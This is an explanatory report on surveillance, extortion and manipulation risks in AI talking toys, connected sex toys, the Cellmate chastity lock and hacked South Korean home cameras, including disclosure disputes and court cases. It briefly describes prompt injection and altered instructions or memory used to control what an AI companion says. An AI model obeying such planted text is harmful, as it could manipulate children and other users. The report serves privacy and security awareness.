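# Companion robots, talking toys and intimate devices as targets for surveillance, extortion and manipulation

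## What companion devices record, and who can reach it

A companion device is a physical product, used at home or on the body, that senses its owner and responds by speech, movement or touch. The class includes connected sex toys, stuffed animals that hold conversations, desktop robots, robot vacuums with cameras, voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa, and the first humanoid robots for the home. Most connect to the internet, and many send some of what they sense to computers the maker runs. This lets a small, cheap machine hold a conversation, but it also means people other than the owner may be able to access what the machine has gathered or control what it does next.

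Mattel's Hello Barbie doll used speech recognition before the current wave of AI, though only for narrow tasks. Newer toys from companies such as Curio and Bondu run on large language models, the software behind chatbots for adults. These toys can talk about almost anything, but they also make the errors and inappropriate remarks that such models produce, according to *Toys that listen, talk, and play* (2026). In a survey of 1,004 parents of children aged 8 or under, 49% had bought such a toy or were considering it, according to Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026). For adults, the sex doll maker RealDoll plans to sell robots for around $22,000 with AI memory that carries over between the doll, an app and handheld toys, according to SEXTECHGUIDE's *RealDoll's New AI Sex Robots Have Memory and Boundaries* (2026).

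### One sentence, from microphone to archive

Suppose a seven-year-old tells a talking bear that her father has moved out. The bear contains a microphone, a speaker, a small processor and a Wi-Fi chip, but in most designs it can't interpret the sentence itself, so her speech is processed elsewhere. *Foundational Cybersecurity Activities for IoT Product Manufacturers* (Fagan, Megas and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, treats the device, its phone app and the maker's servers as components of a single product, because the product would stop working without any one of them.

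Some toys start recording after a wake word. Others listen constantly, according to *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), for which the American child-advocacy group Common Sense Media tested the talking toys Grem, Bondu and Miko 3. Anyone in the room can hear a toy's answers, and a brother or babysitter can pick it up and ask it questions. Data that never leaves the toy stays within the household. The maker of Miko 3 told NPR that its robot processes images for facial recognition on the device and never sends them out (*Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI*, 2025).

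Speech usually leaves the toy. A parent sets the toy up through a phone app, which relays the data in some products and only displays it afterwards in others. Curio, the maker of Grem, told NPR that it encourages parents to monitor conversations in its app. So if a father has moved out but his phone is still logged in, he may read his daughter's remark about his leaving the same evening she makes it. Anyone else with the password can do the same. Gaining access to another person's account without their permission is called account takeover.

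The data then goes to the back end, the maker's servers, which store it and pass commands to devices. Software there turns the sound into text and adds what the system already holds about the child, such as her name, age and earlier conversations. The maker's engineers may be able to open these files, and so may contractors who run the servers or label the data to improve the software. *A Roomba photographed a woman on the toilet* (Pringle, 2023) recounts how a vacuum's pictures got from the labelling stage to social media. Fagan and colleagues say a product should limit access to what a clear purpose requires, including access by the manufacturer.

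The text then goes to a language model, often run by another company, which composes the answer. NPR reported that OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had suspended a toy maker, so a supplier the parents never dealt with may be able to stop a toy from answering. It is less clear from outside what data such suppliers receive. Senator Blackburn's office sent toy makers a letter asking whether they share data with analytics firms, cloud services or AI model providers. An outsider can sometimes interfere at this point without breaking into anything by using prompt injection, which is text or speech that the AI system treats as instructions although it comes from someone with no right to give them.

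Copies of a toy's spoken replies remain stored after the toy plays them. In February 2026, two US senators wrote that the toy maker Miko had left what appeared to be all of its toy's audio replies in a database open to anyone, according to 700WLW's *AI Toy Maker Reportedly Exposed Thousands Of Responses To Children* (2026). The files did not include the children's own speech, but they often included their names. Replies alone can also reveal what a child said. For example, the reply "I'm sorry your dad moved out, Emma" would reveal what Emma had told the toy.

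How long the copies last depends on the maker. Common Sense Media found that most AI toys store data in the cloud, that deletion is often incomplete or impossible, and that the data may be used to train AI models. The National (2025) reported that Miko warned customers it might share some data with game developers and advertising partners. If someone buys the company, the archive may well go to the buyer, which could be a firm the family has never heard of.

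Over months these remarks build up alongside other kinds of data. The toys that Common Sense Media examined collect voice recordings, transcripts, emotional tone and patterns of use. Robot vacuums add camera images and floor plans. Some systems also draw conclusions about their users. The service behind Eiliko, a desktop companion, turned conversations into profiles of users' relationships and personality traits, according to TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026). Times of use can suggest when a house is empty or, for a sex toy, when its owner has company. Bell, Kwesi and colleagues (2025), in *Is it always watching?*, add that a single robot links sound, pictures and movements to the same person from the start, whereas separate gadgets spread such data across many companies.

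### What a body adds to an app

A phone app could collect much of this data, but a robot can also move its camera from room to room on its own. *Beyond Tasks* (Menik and Jayalath, 2026) proposes robot pets that learn from living with people, and acknowledges that the sensing that makes them better company also increases the amount and sensitivity of the data they hold. Collecting less data is hard to reconcile with a product whose appeal lies in getting to know its owner.

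People also use companion devices in places where they expect privacy. Common Sense Media stresses that toys record in bedrooms and play spaces, and people use sex toys in even more private moments. Someone who takes over a chat app can send words. If they take over a device with motors, they may also be able to drive it into another room, or start and stop it while it is touching its owner.

Trust may also affect how much people tell a device. *Toys that listen, talk, and play* notes that fluent, responsive speech leads people to ascribe feelings and intentions to whatever is speaking. Bell and colleagues cite earlier research which found that users tell more to chatbots that seem more human, and follow their product recommendations more readily. Applying those findings to robots and toys is an inference, though a plausible one. Toy makers seem to rely on a similar effect. Common Sense Media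 found toys that remember conversations, use the child's name and tailor their answers, and it regards these features as deliberate ways to create attachment. Only 22% of the parents it polled wanted an AI toy to be a companion, and 56% explicitly did not.

### What people expect a robot to watch and hear

Bell and colleagues interviewed 19 American adults in March and April 2024 to explore whether owners foresee these risks. All 19 had owned a smart home device and used an AI chatbot. The researchers described an imaginary household robot that combined the features of five models then on sale, including Eilik and Amazon's Astro. It could recognise faces and voices, adapt to its users, map the home and connect to the internet. To make the robot seem real, the researchers told participants that a company was developing it, and they admitted the deception afterwards. They asked about buying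 the robot for oneself, a child, an elderly relative or a shared household, and about using it for teaching, medicine and therapy. They did not bring up privacy or security until the last part of the interview.

Nearly all participants raised privacy unprompted. About half worried about audio and video, including recordings made while nobody was using the robot. Only a few worried that it could move around and map the home, although one woman imagined it going through her purse to look at her credit cards. Nobody mentioned risks specific to AI, such as a model memorising personal details in training and later repeating them to a stranger. About half had never heard the term "social robot", and most explained it in terms of products they knew, such as Alexa or ChatGPT. Few worried about movement and mapping probably because they were applying their fears about smart speakers, which stay in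 one place.

The answers also depended on whose robot it was. Most participants had little or no worry about a robot of their own, but most had at least one security or privacy concern about a child's. About half feared that, in a shared home, their information would leak to the people they lived with. A few feared that a robot would coax secrets out of elderly relatives. One woman did imagine an outsider controlling the robot, and said it should not become "a vehicle through which I can be abused and harassed by others".

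Participants asked for a light or sound that signals recording, covers for the sensors, a physical off switch, parental controls, and a way to review and delete what the robot had stored. Most of these work at the device or in the app. A camera cover blocks the camera, for example, but doesn't protect a transcript already stored on a server. About half of the participants also wanted to know how the maker protects its data, which is a more useful question but one a buyer can hardly answer alone. The nineteen participants were mostly well educated and had never lived with the robot, so they don't represent the public, but their answers show which dangers come readily to mind.

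### Surveillance, extortion and manipulation

Someone with access to a companion device can use it for surveillance, extortion or manipulation, and each has different requirements. Surveillance means watching, listening to or reading about someone without their permission. It requires only access to the data, and the watcher does not need to know who the person is.

Extortion is a demand backed by a threat. The extortionist needs leverage, which may be an embarrassing recording or control of a device that the victim wants back, and a link to a real person. A transcript filed under a random number can't be used to threaten anyone until someone connects it to a name, an employer or a spouse. Linking a pseudonymous account to a real person is called deanonymisation, and a maker that stores email addresses beside intimate data makes it much easier.

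Manipulation means changing what someone believes or does. It becomes covert influence when the person behind it hides the attempt or their identity. Manipulating someone through a companion device requires control over what the device says. The maker already has that control and doesn't need to exploit a flaw. An outsider might gain it by altering the device's instructions or stored memory, as a researcher did with an Eiliko. A leaked archive of old conversations doesn't give a manipulator that control, though it would help them find the user's vulnerabilities.

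### How one fault opens a whole fleet

Software has an authorisation fault when it verifies who a user is but fails to check what that user may see or control. A hotel would have the same fault if its receptionist carefully inspected every guest's passport, then handed over the key to any room the guest asked for. The fault is easy to overlook because the product behaves normally for customers who try to reach only their own data and devices.

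A companion device keeps a connection open to its maker's servers, called the back end, and carries out the commands that arrive over it. An intruder therefore does not need to break through anyone's home router. If the back end accepts the intruder's request, it passes the command to the device as though the owner had sent it. The same code handles requests for every customer, so a flaw in it can expose the maker's whole fleet, meaning all the devices that connect to the back end. Fortune (2026) reports that a man who could prove he owned one robot vacuum gained access to nearly 7,000 of them in 24 countries this way.

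A system's attack surface is all the points at which an outsider could reach it or its data. For a talking bear, that includes the app, the servers and the suppliers as well as the toy. *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), published by the small British trade site Modern Robotics & A.I., describes a new database of robot weaknesses, most of which attackers can exploit without touching the machine. One advantage of central servers is that the maker can fix a fault there for everyone at once, without owners having to install anything.

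### Exposure, exploitation and disclosure

Exposure means that outsiders could have reached data or controls, whether or not anyone hostile did, while exploitation means that a hostile party is known to have used the flaw. News reports often call both a "hack". HotHardware's *AI Toy Privacy Fumble Exposes 50,000 Private Chat Logs With Kids* reports that the toy maker Bondu left more than 50,000 chat logs between children and its stuffed animals in a web console that anyone with a Gmail account could enter. Security researchers discovered this by logging in. Bondu closed the console quickly once it heard and said it had found no evidence of misuse by anyone else, so on this account the case is a serious exposure with no known exploitation.

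A company that keeps no record of who opened which file can truthfully say it has "no evidence" of improper access, so how reassuring that statement is depends on the company's logs. Fagan and colleagues accordingly list incident detection, which means monitoring a product for signs of a breach, among the things a maker's customers need.

The Bondu researchers told the maker about the flaw before the public heard of it, which is the core of coordinated disclosure. A researcher finds a flaw, confirms it while touching as little of other people's data as possible, and reports it privately. The maker reproduces and repairs the problem, and the researcher publishes after the fix or after an agreed delay. Waiting avoids revealing the flaw to criminals while customers are still exposed, and publishing eventually informs customers and keeps pressure on the maker. The procedure needs someone at the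 company to read the report, so Fagan and colleagues include a vulnerability disclosure programme, a standing channel for such reports, among the services a manufacturer can provide. Where a maker has no such channel or ignores it, researchers tend to turn to journalists. According to Fortune, the man with the 7,000 vacuums took his discovery to The Verge, a technology news site.

Far more is known about flaws in companion devices than about who has exploited them. Researchers publish the flaws they find, but criminals have no reason to, and people whose privacy has been violated through a sex toy or bedroom camera have good reason to keep quiet.

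## Connected sex toys: We-Vibe and Lovense

We-Vibe and Lovense toys connect to the internet through a phone. Each toy pairs with the phone over Bluetooth, a short-range radio link, and an app relays commands from a partner who may be in another country. The maker writes the app and runs its servers, so it is better placed than any hacker to learn when and how a customer uses the toy. The We-Vibe case, which began in 2016, was about the maker collecting this information and did not involve a hacker.

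### We-Vibe: the maker as the watcher

Standard Innovation, an Ottawa company, sold We-Vibe vibrators with an app called We-Connect that let couples exchange messages, hold video calls and control each other's toys. On 5 August 2016, at the DEF CON hacker conference, researchers presented findings from reverse engineering such toys to learn what their software does. In the abstract of their talk, DEF CON's *Breaking the Internet of Vibrating Things* (2016), they asked whether people would mind a manufacturer tracking their activity and whom they let control their toys.

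Four weeks later a customer sued in Illinois under the initials N.P. Her lawyers alleged in *Class Action Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2016) that the app recorded the date and time of every session and the strength and pattern of vibration the user chose. They said it sent this data to servers in Canada, along with registered users' email addresses. When couples used the remote-control feature, their communications also passed through those servers, and the company kept at least the toy's temperature and battery level. Such readings could help an engineer spot a failing motor, but that does not seem to require a customer's email address.

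The lawyers argued that copying commands on their way from phone to toy broke the US federal Wiretap Act, which bans intercepting communications. *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2017) records that Standard Innovation denied any wrongdoing and maintained that its customers had consented. The two sides agreed on the main terms of a settlement in a day of mediation that November, so no court decided who was right.

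Standard Innovation agreed to pay 5 million Canadian dollars, then about US$3.75 million. According to *Plaintiffs’ Motion for and Memorandum in Support of Preliminary Approval* (2017), this was the full amount of the company's insurance policy, so the sum reflects the size of its cover as much as its treatment of customers. Four-fifths went into a fund for the 100,000 or more Americans who had controlled a toy with the app, and the rest into one for roughly 300,000 buyers. The plaintiffs' lawyers expected payments of about US$500 for each app user and about $40 for each person who had only bought a toy, though news reports focused on the US$10,000 maximum for app users.

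The judge approved the deal on 15 August 2017. That October, readers of the lawsuit-tracking site Top Class Actions reported cheques of up to $128.16. Since claimants shared a fixed pot, the shortfall probably means that more people claimed than the lawyers had predicted. Claiming was somewhat awkward because the form asked for a full name, postal address, telephone number and email address, and a statement that the claimant had used the app to control a We-Vibe. N.P. herself had sued anonymously, with the court's permission (Fortune, 2017).

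Standard Innovation also agreed to delete the email addresses it had gathered at registration and its records of times, dates, intensities, patterns, temperatures and battery levels. For at least three years, the app would have no registration step and would not collect email addresses, except from people who wanted the newsletter or chose to register their product. The company could still collect aggregate statistics that identified nobody if it told users and let them opt out. Dropping registration was probably more valuable than deleting the data the company already held, because logs are hard to tie to a person when the app never collects an email address.

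We-Vibe said that no outsider had hacked its customers' data, and nobody appears to have shown otherwise. The case therefore concerns alleged surveillance by the maker, with no known exploitation by anyone else.

### Lovense's early warnings

Lovense, a Hong Kong company, built its business around user accounts. According to Kaspersky's *Lovense vulnerabilities*, the company's customers include long-distance couples and webcam performers, whose audiences can control a toy during a live broadcast, and opening an account requires an email address. These addresses have long caused problems.

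In November 2016 Internet of Dongs, a project that examines the security of sex toys, reported three flaws to Lovense. Two let an outsider test whether an email address had a Lovense account. The third was that the server gave out the email addresses of people who had shared vibration patterns, although the app never displayed them. Internet of Dongs' *Lovense DVE Reports* (2016) lists a remedy for each flaw. Lovense limited how fast anyone could run such tests, blanked the address field and retired one service. Kaspersky's charge that Lovense ignored its vulnerabilities for eight years is therefore too harsh about these three. But Lovense had also promised a larger overhaul of its account system "for the near future", and more than eight years later its chat system still identified people by their email addresses.

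In *Compromising unencrypted butt plug comms*, Alex Lomas (2017) of the security firm Pen Test Partners reported that Lovense's Body Chat app sent typed messages unencrypted, along with both partners' email addresses and the toy's serial number. Anyone able to intercept the traffic, such as an employer or internet provider, could read the messages. Lovense had promised in its privacy statement that chat logs never passed through its servers and that it encrypted what couples sent each other. The company answered Lomas's report within two days and promised a repair for July, then for August. The current version still had the flaw when he published in October.

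That same year, customers complained that the app had recorded their remote sex sessions. According to Security Affairs, Lovense called this a "minor bug" affecting Android phones and insisted that no data had gone to its servers. Even if that is true, "minor" understates the problem, because a recording stored on a phone can still do harm if a partner, a child or a thief opens it.

A customer known as S.D. sued in January 2018, alleging that Body Chat, like We-Connect, had logged when and how intensely couples used their toys and stored this with their email addresses. In May 2019 a federal judge in California, Jeffrey White, let most of the case proceed. The Wiretap Act protects the content of a communication but not the automatically generated record that it took place. White treated the date and time of use as part of that record, but held that the vibration strength one partner chose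 for the other was content. He called it "the very essence of this particular type of touch-based communication", according to Courthouse News Service's *Judge Forwards Class Action Suit Against Adult Toy Maker*. No court had made such a finding before, according to Law360's *S.D. v. Hytto Ltd., d/b/a/ Lovense*. The ruling did not establish that Lovense had done what S.D. alleged, but it meant that American law might protect vibration settings as the content of a communication.

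Buyers could have found some reassurance in *Lovense Hush*, an entry in Mozilla's independent guide to connected products. It found that the toy met minimum security standards, citing the toy's encryption and a requirement that passwords have at least eight characters of mixed types. These checks are sensible, but they can't show what data a server will give someone who never enters a password.

In *Lovense*, BobDaHacker (2025) collected the accounts of several researchers who had found security flaws in the company's systems. One reported in 2022 that the chat system exposed email addresses, and got no response. In September 2023 another, known as Krissy, reported a way to get into other people's accounts and a simple way to convert usernames into email addresses and back. Lovense announced a fix that month and asked her to check it. She replied that both flaws still worked. The company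 lowered its rating of their severity and paid her $350. When she asked the next year for permission to publish, it closed the report as resolved. A third researcher said that Lovense had offered two free sex toys as a reward for finding the same flaws.

### Two faults in combination

The pseudonymous researcher BobDaHacker found the email leak by accident, after muting another user and noticing that person's address in the data the app sent to the server. Further investigation showed that an authorisation fault let anyone with an account get the email address behind any Lovense username. The researchers wrote a program that could look up an address in less than a second.

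Eva, a colleague, then did most of the work on a second, more serious fault. One Lovense app could obtain a login token, which keeps a user signed in, by supplying an email address and no password. The server did not verify who was making the request, so anyone who knew a user's email address could get into that user's account. The tokens worked for several Lovense products, including the tools webcam performers use at work, and the researchers also got into accounts with administrator privileges, according to Kaspersky.

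Each fault was bad alone, and together they let anyone take over an account using only its username, which performers have to advertise. BobDaHacker used the numbers that Lovense gave to new accounts to calculate that 11,367,391 accounts existed on 28 July 2025.

### Why an email address matters here

An email address leaked from Lovense's records can bring more than spam, because it reveals that its owner has probably bought or used a sex toy. The danger is greater for performers, many of whom keep their stage identity strictly separate from their legal one. People often put their surname in an email address and use the same address for a bank, a professional network and a child's school. A stranger who knows a performer's stage name and obtains the address may need only a search engine to find the performer's employer.

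Blackmail first requires deanonymisation of this kind. A blackmailer who has watched a performer's broadcasts already has material that could embarrass her in front of her family. Her email address helps the blackmailer find her family and provides somewhere to send the demand. The account-checking flaws of 2016 would also have let someone who already knew a colleague's email address find out whether that colleague used Lovense. BobDaHacker found another flaw of the same kind in 2025.

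Account takeover could add to the leverage by exposing whatever the account holds. An intruder might also have been able to send commands to a toy, though that is an inference from what the accounts are for, and BobDaHacker does not describe doing it. Pen Test Partners' *Adult IoT toys. Privacy invasion or worse?* had warned that flaws in such products might lead to extortion over stolen images and video. Criminals demanded ransoms from owners of the Cellmate, a connected chastity device. BobDaHacker and Kaspersky describe lookups of Lovense users but no demands for money.

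Kaspersky advises people to register for adult services with an email address that they use for nothing else and that gives no clue to their identity. This keeps a username from being traced to a name, but only for people who think of it before signing up. A manufacturer can provide this protection to all its users. After the Lovense news, We-Vibe told Erotic Trade Only that its app had no email registration, user search or passwords. The settlement's three-year obligations had long expired by then. Lovense would find this harder to copy because its performers want strangers to find them, but a public username does not have to reveal a private email address.

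### Fourteen months or two days

BobDaHacker, Eva and a third researcher, Rebane, reported both faults on 26 March 2025 with help from Internet of Dongs. Two days later they also filed them on HackerOne, a platform where companies receive such reports and pay bounties for them. Lovense quickly confirmed the faults, and in April it paid $1,000 for the email leak and $3,000 for the account takeover, which it had at first declined to rate as critical. Some news reports, including Engadget's *A Lovense security flaw may be letting people take over accounts*, mention only the $3,000.

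On 4 June Lovense told the researchers that it had already fixed the takeover fault, but they found that it had not. It said that repairing the email leak would take about ten months, plus at least four more to complete the solution. The company had rejected a one-month fix because every customer would have needed to update the app immediately and older versions would have stopped working properly. After the researchers objected, it set earlier dates. A forced update in mid-July made the leak harder to exploit but did not close it. BobDaHacker published the findings on 28 July, and by 30 July Lovense had repaired both faults.

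That contrast made headlines, but it is slightly unfair to Lovense. In a statement printed in Erotic Trade Only's *Lovense responds to security concerns*, chief executive Dan Liu said that the 14-month plan had finished early because his staff had put more resources into it, and that calling the problem "fixable in two days" was misleading. BobDaHacker conceded in a post that a proper repair meant changing databases, message routing and every app, which would take months. Lovense had had four months by then, so it probably spent the final two days switching to a system it had largely prepared. But Liu also said that customers who didn't upgrade would lose some features. Lovense had refused to impose much the same loss in June, when it chose to leave millions of addresses exposed instead.

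Researchers typically give a company about three months before they publish, according to the technology news site DIGIT. BobDaHacker waited four months before publishing, and had announced the plan on 30 May. Lovense replied in June that it respected the decision and would be grateful to see the text beforehand. After the post was published, Lovense complained to HackerOne of unauthorised disclosure and demanded that the researcher remove all public mentions within 48 hours or face a ban. HackerOne initially sided with Lovense, because it read the company's request to see the text as a condition, and said that publishing could put users at risk.

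HackerOne's second point has some merit. The post was detailed and the email leak still worked, so for two days anyone could have learned the method from it. A warning that left out the method would have been safer, but Lovense, which was telling journalists that it had fixed the leak in June, could have denied it more easily. However, Krissy kept quiet for nearly two years, in line with the platform's rules, and the fault she had reported stayed open. With a disclosure deadline, it would have been fixed or made public in 2023. Secrecy also protects users only while nobody hostile knows of the flaw, and at least four other people or groups had already found some version of these flaws.

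### "No evidence" of misuse

Liu said there was no evidence that anyone had compromised or misused user data, and that his lawyers were looking into legal action over "erroneous reports". BobDaHacker disputes the claim about user data. After publication, people told the researcher that commercial lookup sites, which compile information about a person from a username or email address, had used the flaws until Lovense fixed them. Screenshots showed that some of these sites had a feature for Lovense accounts. Kaspersky also concludes that operators of such sites had apparently been harvesting email addresses to identify users. The operator of one site and some friends sent BobDaHacker abusive messages.

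This makes exploitation likely, but the public evidence doesn't prove it. A screenshot of a Lovense feature doesn't show whether the site was revealing hidden addresses or only checking, by some other route, whether an account existed. BobDaHacker, hedging with "I think", also linked to a webcam performer's post that seemed to describe someone using the email leak against her.

Lovense could settle part of the question with its logs, if it kept them from at least 2022, when a researcher reported the leak. Whoever searched them would have to know what to look for. Muting a stranger or adding a contact is ordinary behaviour in a social app, so a single malicious lookup might look like normal use, though thousands from one account would stand out. An intruder with a valid login token could also pass for the real customer unless the logs recorded how the server had issued it. Liu did not say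 how far back the company had searched, what patterns it had looked for or whether anyone outside had checked the result.

Even perfect logs would cover only what happened on Lovense's servers. If someone copied a performer's email address in 2023 and emailed her a threat two years later, it would go to her private inbox, and the company would learn of it only if she complained.

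## Demands for money and sale of footage: Cellmate and South Korea's home cameras

The evidence of criminal use is firmer for two other kinds of device than for Lovense's systems, since nobody has proved that a criminal made money from the flaws in those systems. In late 2020 someone locked owners out of the Cellmate, a connected chastity device, and demanded bitcoin to restore access. In November 2025 South Korean police announced the arrest of four people over break-ins to about 120,000 internet-connected cameras, and said that two of them had sold sexual footage. Fixed cameras aren't companion devices, but many household robots carry similar cameras, and people keep both in rooms where they undress.

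### What Qiui left open

The Chinese company Qiui sold the Cellmate for $189. It clamps around the wearer's genitals. An app locks and unlocks it over Bluetooth, and there is no physical key. The wearer can let someone else control the lock.

Lomas (2020), in *Smart male chastity lock cock-up*, reported that Qiui's back end answered requests without checking who had sent them. This was a cruder fault than the authorisation flaw behind Lovense's email leak, which an intruder needed an account to exploit. An outsider could obtain Cellmate owners' names, phone numbers, birthdays, private chats, passwords and the exact location where they had opened the app, and could also change who controlled every Cellmate in use. Lomas estimated that copying the whole user database for blackmail would take a couple of days at most, and thought criminals were more likely to exploit the data than the locks.

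Lomas's firm, Pen Test Partners, first wrote to Qiui on 20 April 2020. Qiui replied quickly, then stopped responding once it had the details. After a reminder it promised a fix by 6 June, and on 11 June it released an updated app that used a better-protected connection to the back end. But it left the old, unprotected connection running, and the new one still gave out users' exact locations. Later that month Qiui told a journalist that it had "only" $50,000. Pen Test Partners sent suggested fixes, translated into Chinese, and got no answer. In July the firm warned two British retailers, one of which stopped selling the device.

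Pen Test Partners would usually have asked a company to switch off a leaking server until it was fixed, but here that would have trapped anyone wearing a Cellmate at the time. Qiui may have kept the old connection running for a similar reason, since customers who hadn't updated the app depended on it. Lomas still called leaving it up inexcusable. Announcing a shutdown date would have given those customers time to update or take the device off.

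By October two more researchers had independently found problems with the Cellmate, and Qiui was developing an internal device that could do worse physical harm. Pen Test Partners published its findings on 6 October but left out significant details.

### The screwdriver

Lomas's post began by warning that a locked-in wearer would need an angle grinder or something similar to get free. Qiui's chief executive, Jake Guo, said it was "simply not true" that users could get stuck, Hong Kong Free Press reported. Guo told customers to contact support and, if they couldn't reach anyone, to break open the cap with a screwdriver, as shown in a company video called "When nothing else works". He argued that a traditional steel cage was riskier, because an owner who lost the key would need a grinder or bolt-cutter.

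Lomas doubted that a wearer could get a screwdriver to the required angle and asked whether Guo had "tried this for real". Ken Munro, also of Pen Test Partners, told the BBC that using force with a screwdriver so close to that part of the body seemed very unwise.

Both sides were partly right. Later in the same post, Lomas described a way to open the lock without a grinder, so an attacker probably could not have trapped anyone permanently. Lomas still recommended trying a hospital emergency department first. Guo preferred that users contact customer support, but the company had ignored several messages from researchers that summer.

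### The demands for bitcoin

In January 2021 Vice's *Your Cock Is Mine Now* reported that an attacker had locked people out of their Cellmates and demanded 0.02 bitcoin to return control. That was worth about $750 when the article appeared but about $270 at the time of the attacks, according to a report by the security news site BleepingComputer that Privacy Ninja republished. Since 0.02 bitcoin was worth about $270 around the end of October 2020, the attacks probably began within a month of Lomas's post.

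According to WatchGuard's *Ransomware*, the attacker posed as Guo and sent the demands through the Cellmate app's messages, threatening that anyone who failed to pay by the deadline would be "locked forever". WatchGuard adds that the attacker could reach only devices whose owners had an outdated app. That fits with the fact that Qiui was still running its old connection four months after introducing a safer one.

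It is unclear how many people the attacker locked out. Vice interviewed two victims, and WatchGuard counted three, who may include those two. BleepingComputer described a flood of complaints, some from owners whom the attacker had hit more than once. Lomas confirmed to Vice that some users had received the messages. Together, these accounts establish that the attack was real and affected more than a few people.

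Physical danger is harder to establish. One of the two victims Vice interviewed, whom it calls Robert, found his Cellmate locked but was not wearing it. WatchGuard's informant was not using the device either, and may be the same man. The other victim, RJ, said he no longer had full control of his cage, but Vice did not report whether he was wearing it.

A much worse case reported by Vice was a hoax. In an interview, a "Sam Summers" said he had paid about $1,000, received a demand for more and cut himself while freeing himself with bolt cutters. In March 2021 an Australian comedian, Lewis Spears, revealed that he had invented the story and faked a screenshot to support it. Vice disowned the interview in an update to *We Spoke to a Guy Who Got His Dick Locked* (2021), but stood by its January report, which was based on two other victims, messages between the attacker and his targets, public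 complaints and a company statement. Without the hoax, these reports contain no confirmed payment or injury.

Bitdefender, an antivirus company, wrote that the attacker had "confirmed" that nobody paid. BleepingComputer reported only that the attacker said so in a conversation with someone whose identity it did not know. Bitcoin payments are public, so anyone with the address from a ransom note could check the claim. It is plausible, because the attacker was demanding about $270 for control of a $189 device. An owner who wasn't wearing the device could replace it for less than the ransom, and one who was could first try Qiui's support line or opening it with a screwdriver.

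An American distributor told Vice that the latest version of the app had fixed the flaw. Qiui's European distributor then sent Pen Test Partners the results of two outside security tests, one of the app and one of the back end. On 27 January 2021 Lomas added a note to the original post that "they state" that both sets of problems were resolved, without endorsing the companies' claim.

Publication may have drawn the attacker to the flaw, since the attacks followed so closely. But Pen Test Partners had given Qiui more than five months' notice and left out important details, and other researchers were already finding problems independently. Qiui had also known since June that its repair was incomplete. If Pen Test Partners had stayed silent, owners would have had less reason to update their apps, and those who did update seem to have escaped the attack.

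### 120,000 cameras

The Korean case involved many more devices and a simpler weakness. On 30 November 2025 the Korean National Police Agency said four suspects had broken into about 120,000 cameras in homes and businesses. Most of the hacked cameras had simple passwords, such as a repeated character or consecutive numbers. *120,000 Home and Business IP Cameras Hacked* (Financial News, 2025) reports that the suspects acted separately and gives the police figures for each. The last column of the table below divides the reported earnings by the number of videos.

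| Suspect | Cameras | Videos sold | Earnings | Earnings per video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 63,000 | 545 | 35 million won (about $24,000) | about 64,000 won ($44) |
| B | 70,000 | 648 | 18 million won (about $12,000) | about 28,000 won ($19) |
| C | 15,000 | None found | None found | – |
| D | 136 | None found | None found | – |

A and B received their money in cryptocurrency and had spent it by the time police arrested them. According to Yoon (2025), in *120,000 private cameras hacked, used to record sexual content*, they sold the videos to the operators of websites based abroad. Those sites may have earned more from viewers than they paid the two men, whose material made up about 62% of everything uploaded to one site in a year. C and D kept footage, but police found no evidence that they had distributed it.

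The suspects sold roughly one video for every 110 cameras they broke into. Suspect A earned less than 40 US cents per camera, so the business could be profitable only if breaking in took almost no effort. The suspects' backgrounds also suggest that it was easy. *How IP cameras become South Korea's quiet privacy risk* (Jo, 2025) reports that only one of the four had worked in IT, and that the others were unemployed, self-employed or office workers.

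The four individual totals add up to about 148,000, which is 28,000 more than the police total. News reports don't give the police's explanation for the difference, but a police official told Jo that once someone has hacked a camera, others often target it too. If the difference is due to overlap, up to 28,000 cameras, or nearly a quarter of the police total, were hacked by more than one of the four intruders, who worked independently. A password that one intruder can guess is presumably just as easy for others to guess, so one break-in may be a sign that more will follow.

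The number of hacked cameras is a poor guide to the number of victims. A and B sold no footage from most of the cameras, but a single camera in a sauna or hospital might have recorded hundreds of people. Kim Young-woon, head of the police cyber terror unit, said in an interview that nobody knew how many victims there were, according to The Star's *120,000 home cameras were hacked for sexual videos, South Korean police say* (2025). When police announced the arrests, they had identified 58 affected locations and contacted the people there.

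All four suspects faced hacking charges. Three remained in custody and faced further charges of making or selling sexually exploitative material, some of which involved children. CyberInsider's *South Korea busts hackers who compromised 120000 IP cameras* links the suspect accused of hacking 15,000 cameras to the production of child abuse material, although he did not sell the camera footage. Police also arrested three people for buying or viewing material from such sites.

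No verdict against the four appears to have been reported by early December 2026, but an earlier case gives some idea of what a court might do. In 2021, a security expert who had appeared on television broke into the wall-mounted control panels of about 400,000 households in 638 apartment complexes and tried to sell footage from them. A court sentenced him to four years in prison, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Security Expert Who Invaded Privacy of 400,000 Households Sentenced to 4 Years*.

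The police advised owners to choose complicated passwords and change them at least every six months. This is reasonable advice for people who already have a camera, but the maker decides whether the camera will work with "1234" as its password. Sangjin Lee, a cybersecurity professor at Korea University, told The Star that a product that doesn't make users change the password has a "fundamental flaw". The Science Ministry said it was considering a rule that would require home cameras not to work until the owner set a complex username and password.

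South Korea already had a security certificate for connected products, but it was voluntary and cost makers between 60 million and 200 million won. Jo reports that only 13 of about 3,000 domestic manufacturers applied in the first half of 2025. Chinese companies made nearly 80% of the cameras sold in the country, and none of them had the certificate. The Korea Internet & Security Agency and the Korea Consumer Agency have since started their own checks. Between February and June 2026 they tested ten cameras on sale and judged three inadequate, according to *KISA, 시중 IP카메라 10종 보안 점검...3개 제품 미흡* (방, 2026). They called on manufacturers to promptly fix the flaws they found.

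### Threatening the owner or selling to strangers

A paid ransom brings in more money than the sale of a video. One Cellmate ransom, at $270, was worth about six of A's videos or fourteen of B's. To earn as much as A did from the same number of saleable videos, an extortionist would need at least one victim in six to pay, or one in fourteen to match B. None of the Cellmate attacker's victims paid, if he told the truth.

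Demanding money also takes more work than selling footage. The Cellmate attacker had to reach each victim and answer their questions, and BleepingComputer saw screenshots of him mocking people who asked what had happened. A demand alerts its target, who can then update the app, complain in public or go to the police. A seller never has to speak to the people in the footage, who may not find out they were filmed. The seller can keep watching the same camera and sell to the same customer again.

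The two crimes also require different information. The Cellmate attacker could demand money without finding out who his victims were, because Qiui's app let him message them directly and his leverage was control of the lock. His program also collected information about users, according to the BleepingComputer report, but none of the accounts describes him threatening to tell a victim's family or employer. He was demanding a ransom for control of a device rather than blackmailing people over a secret.

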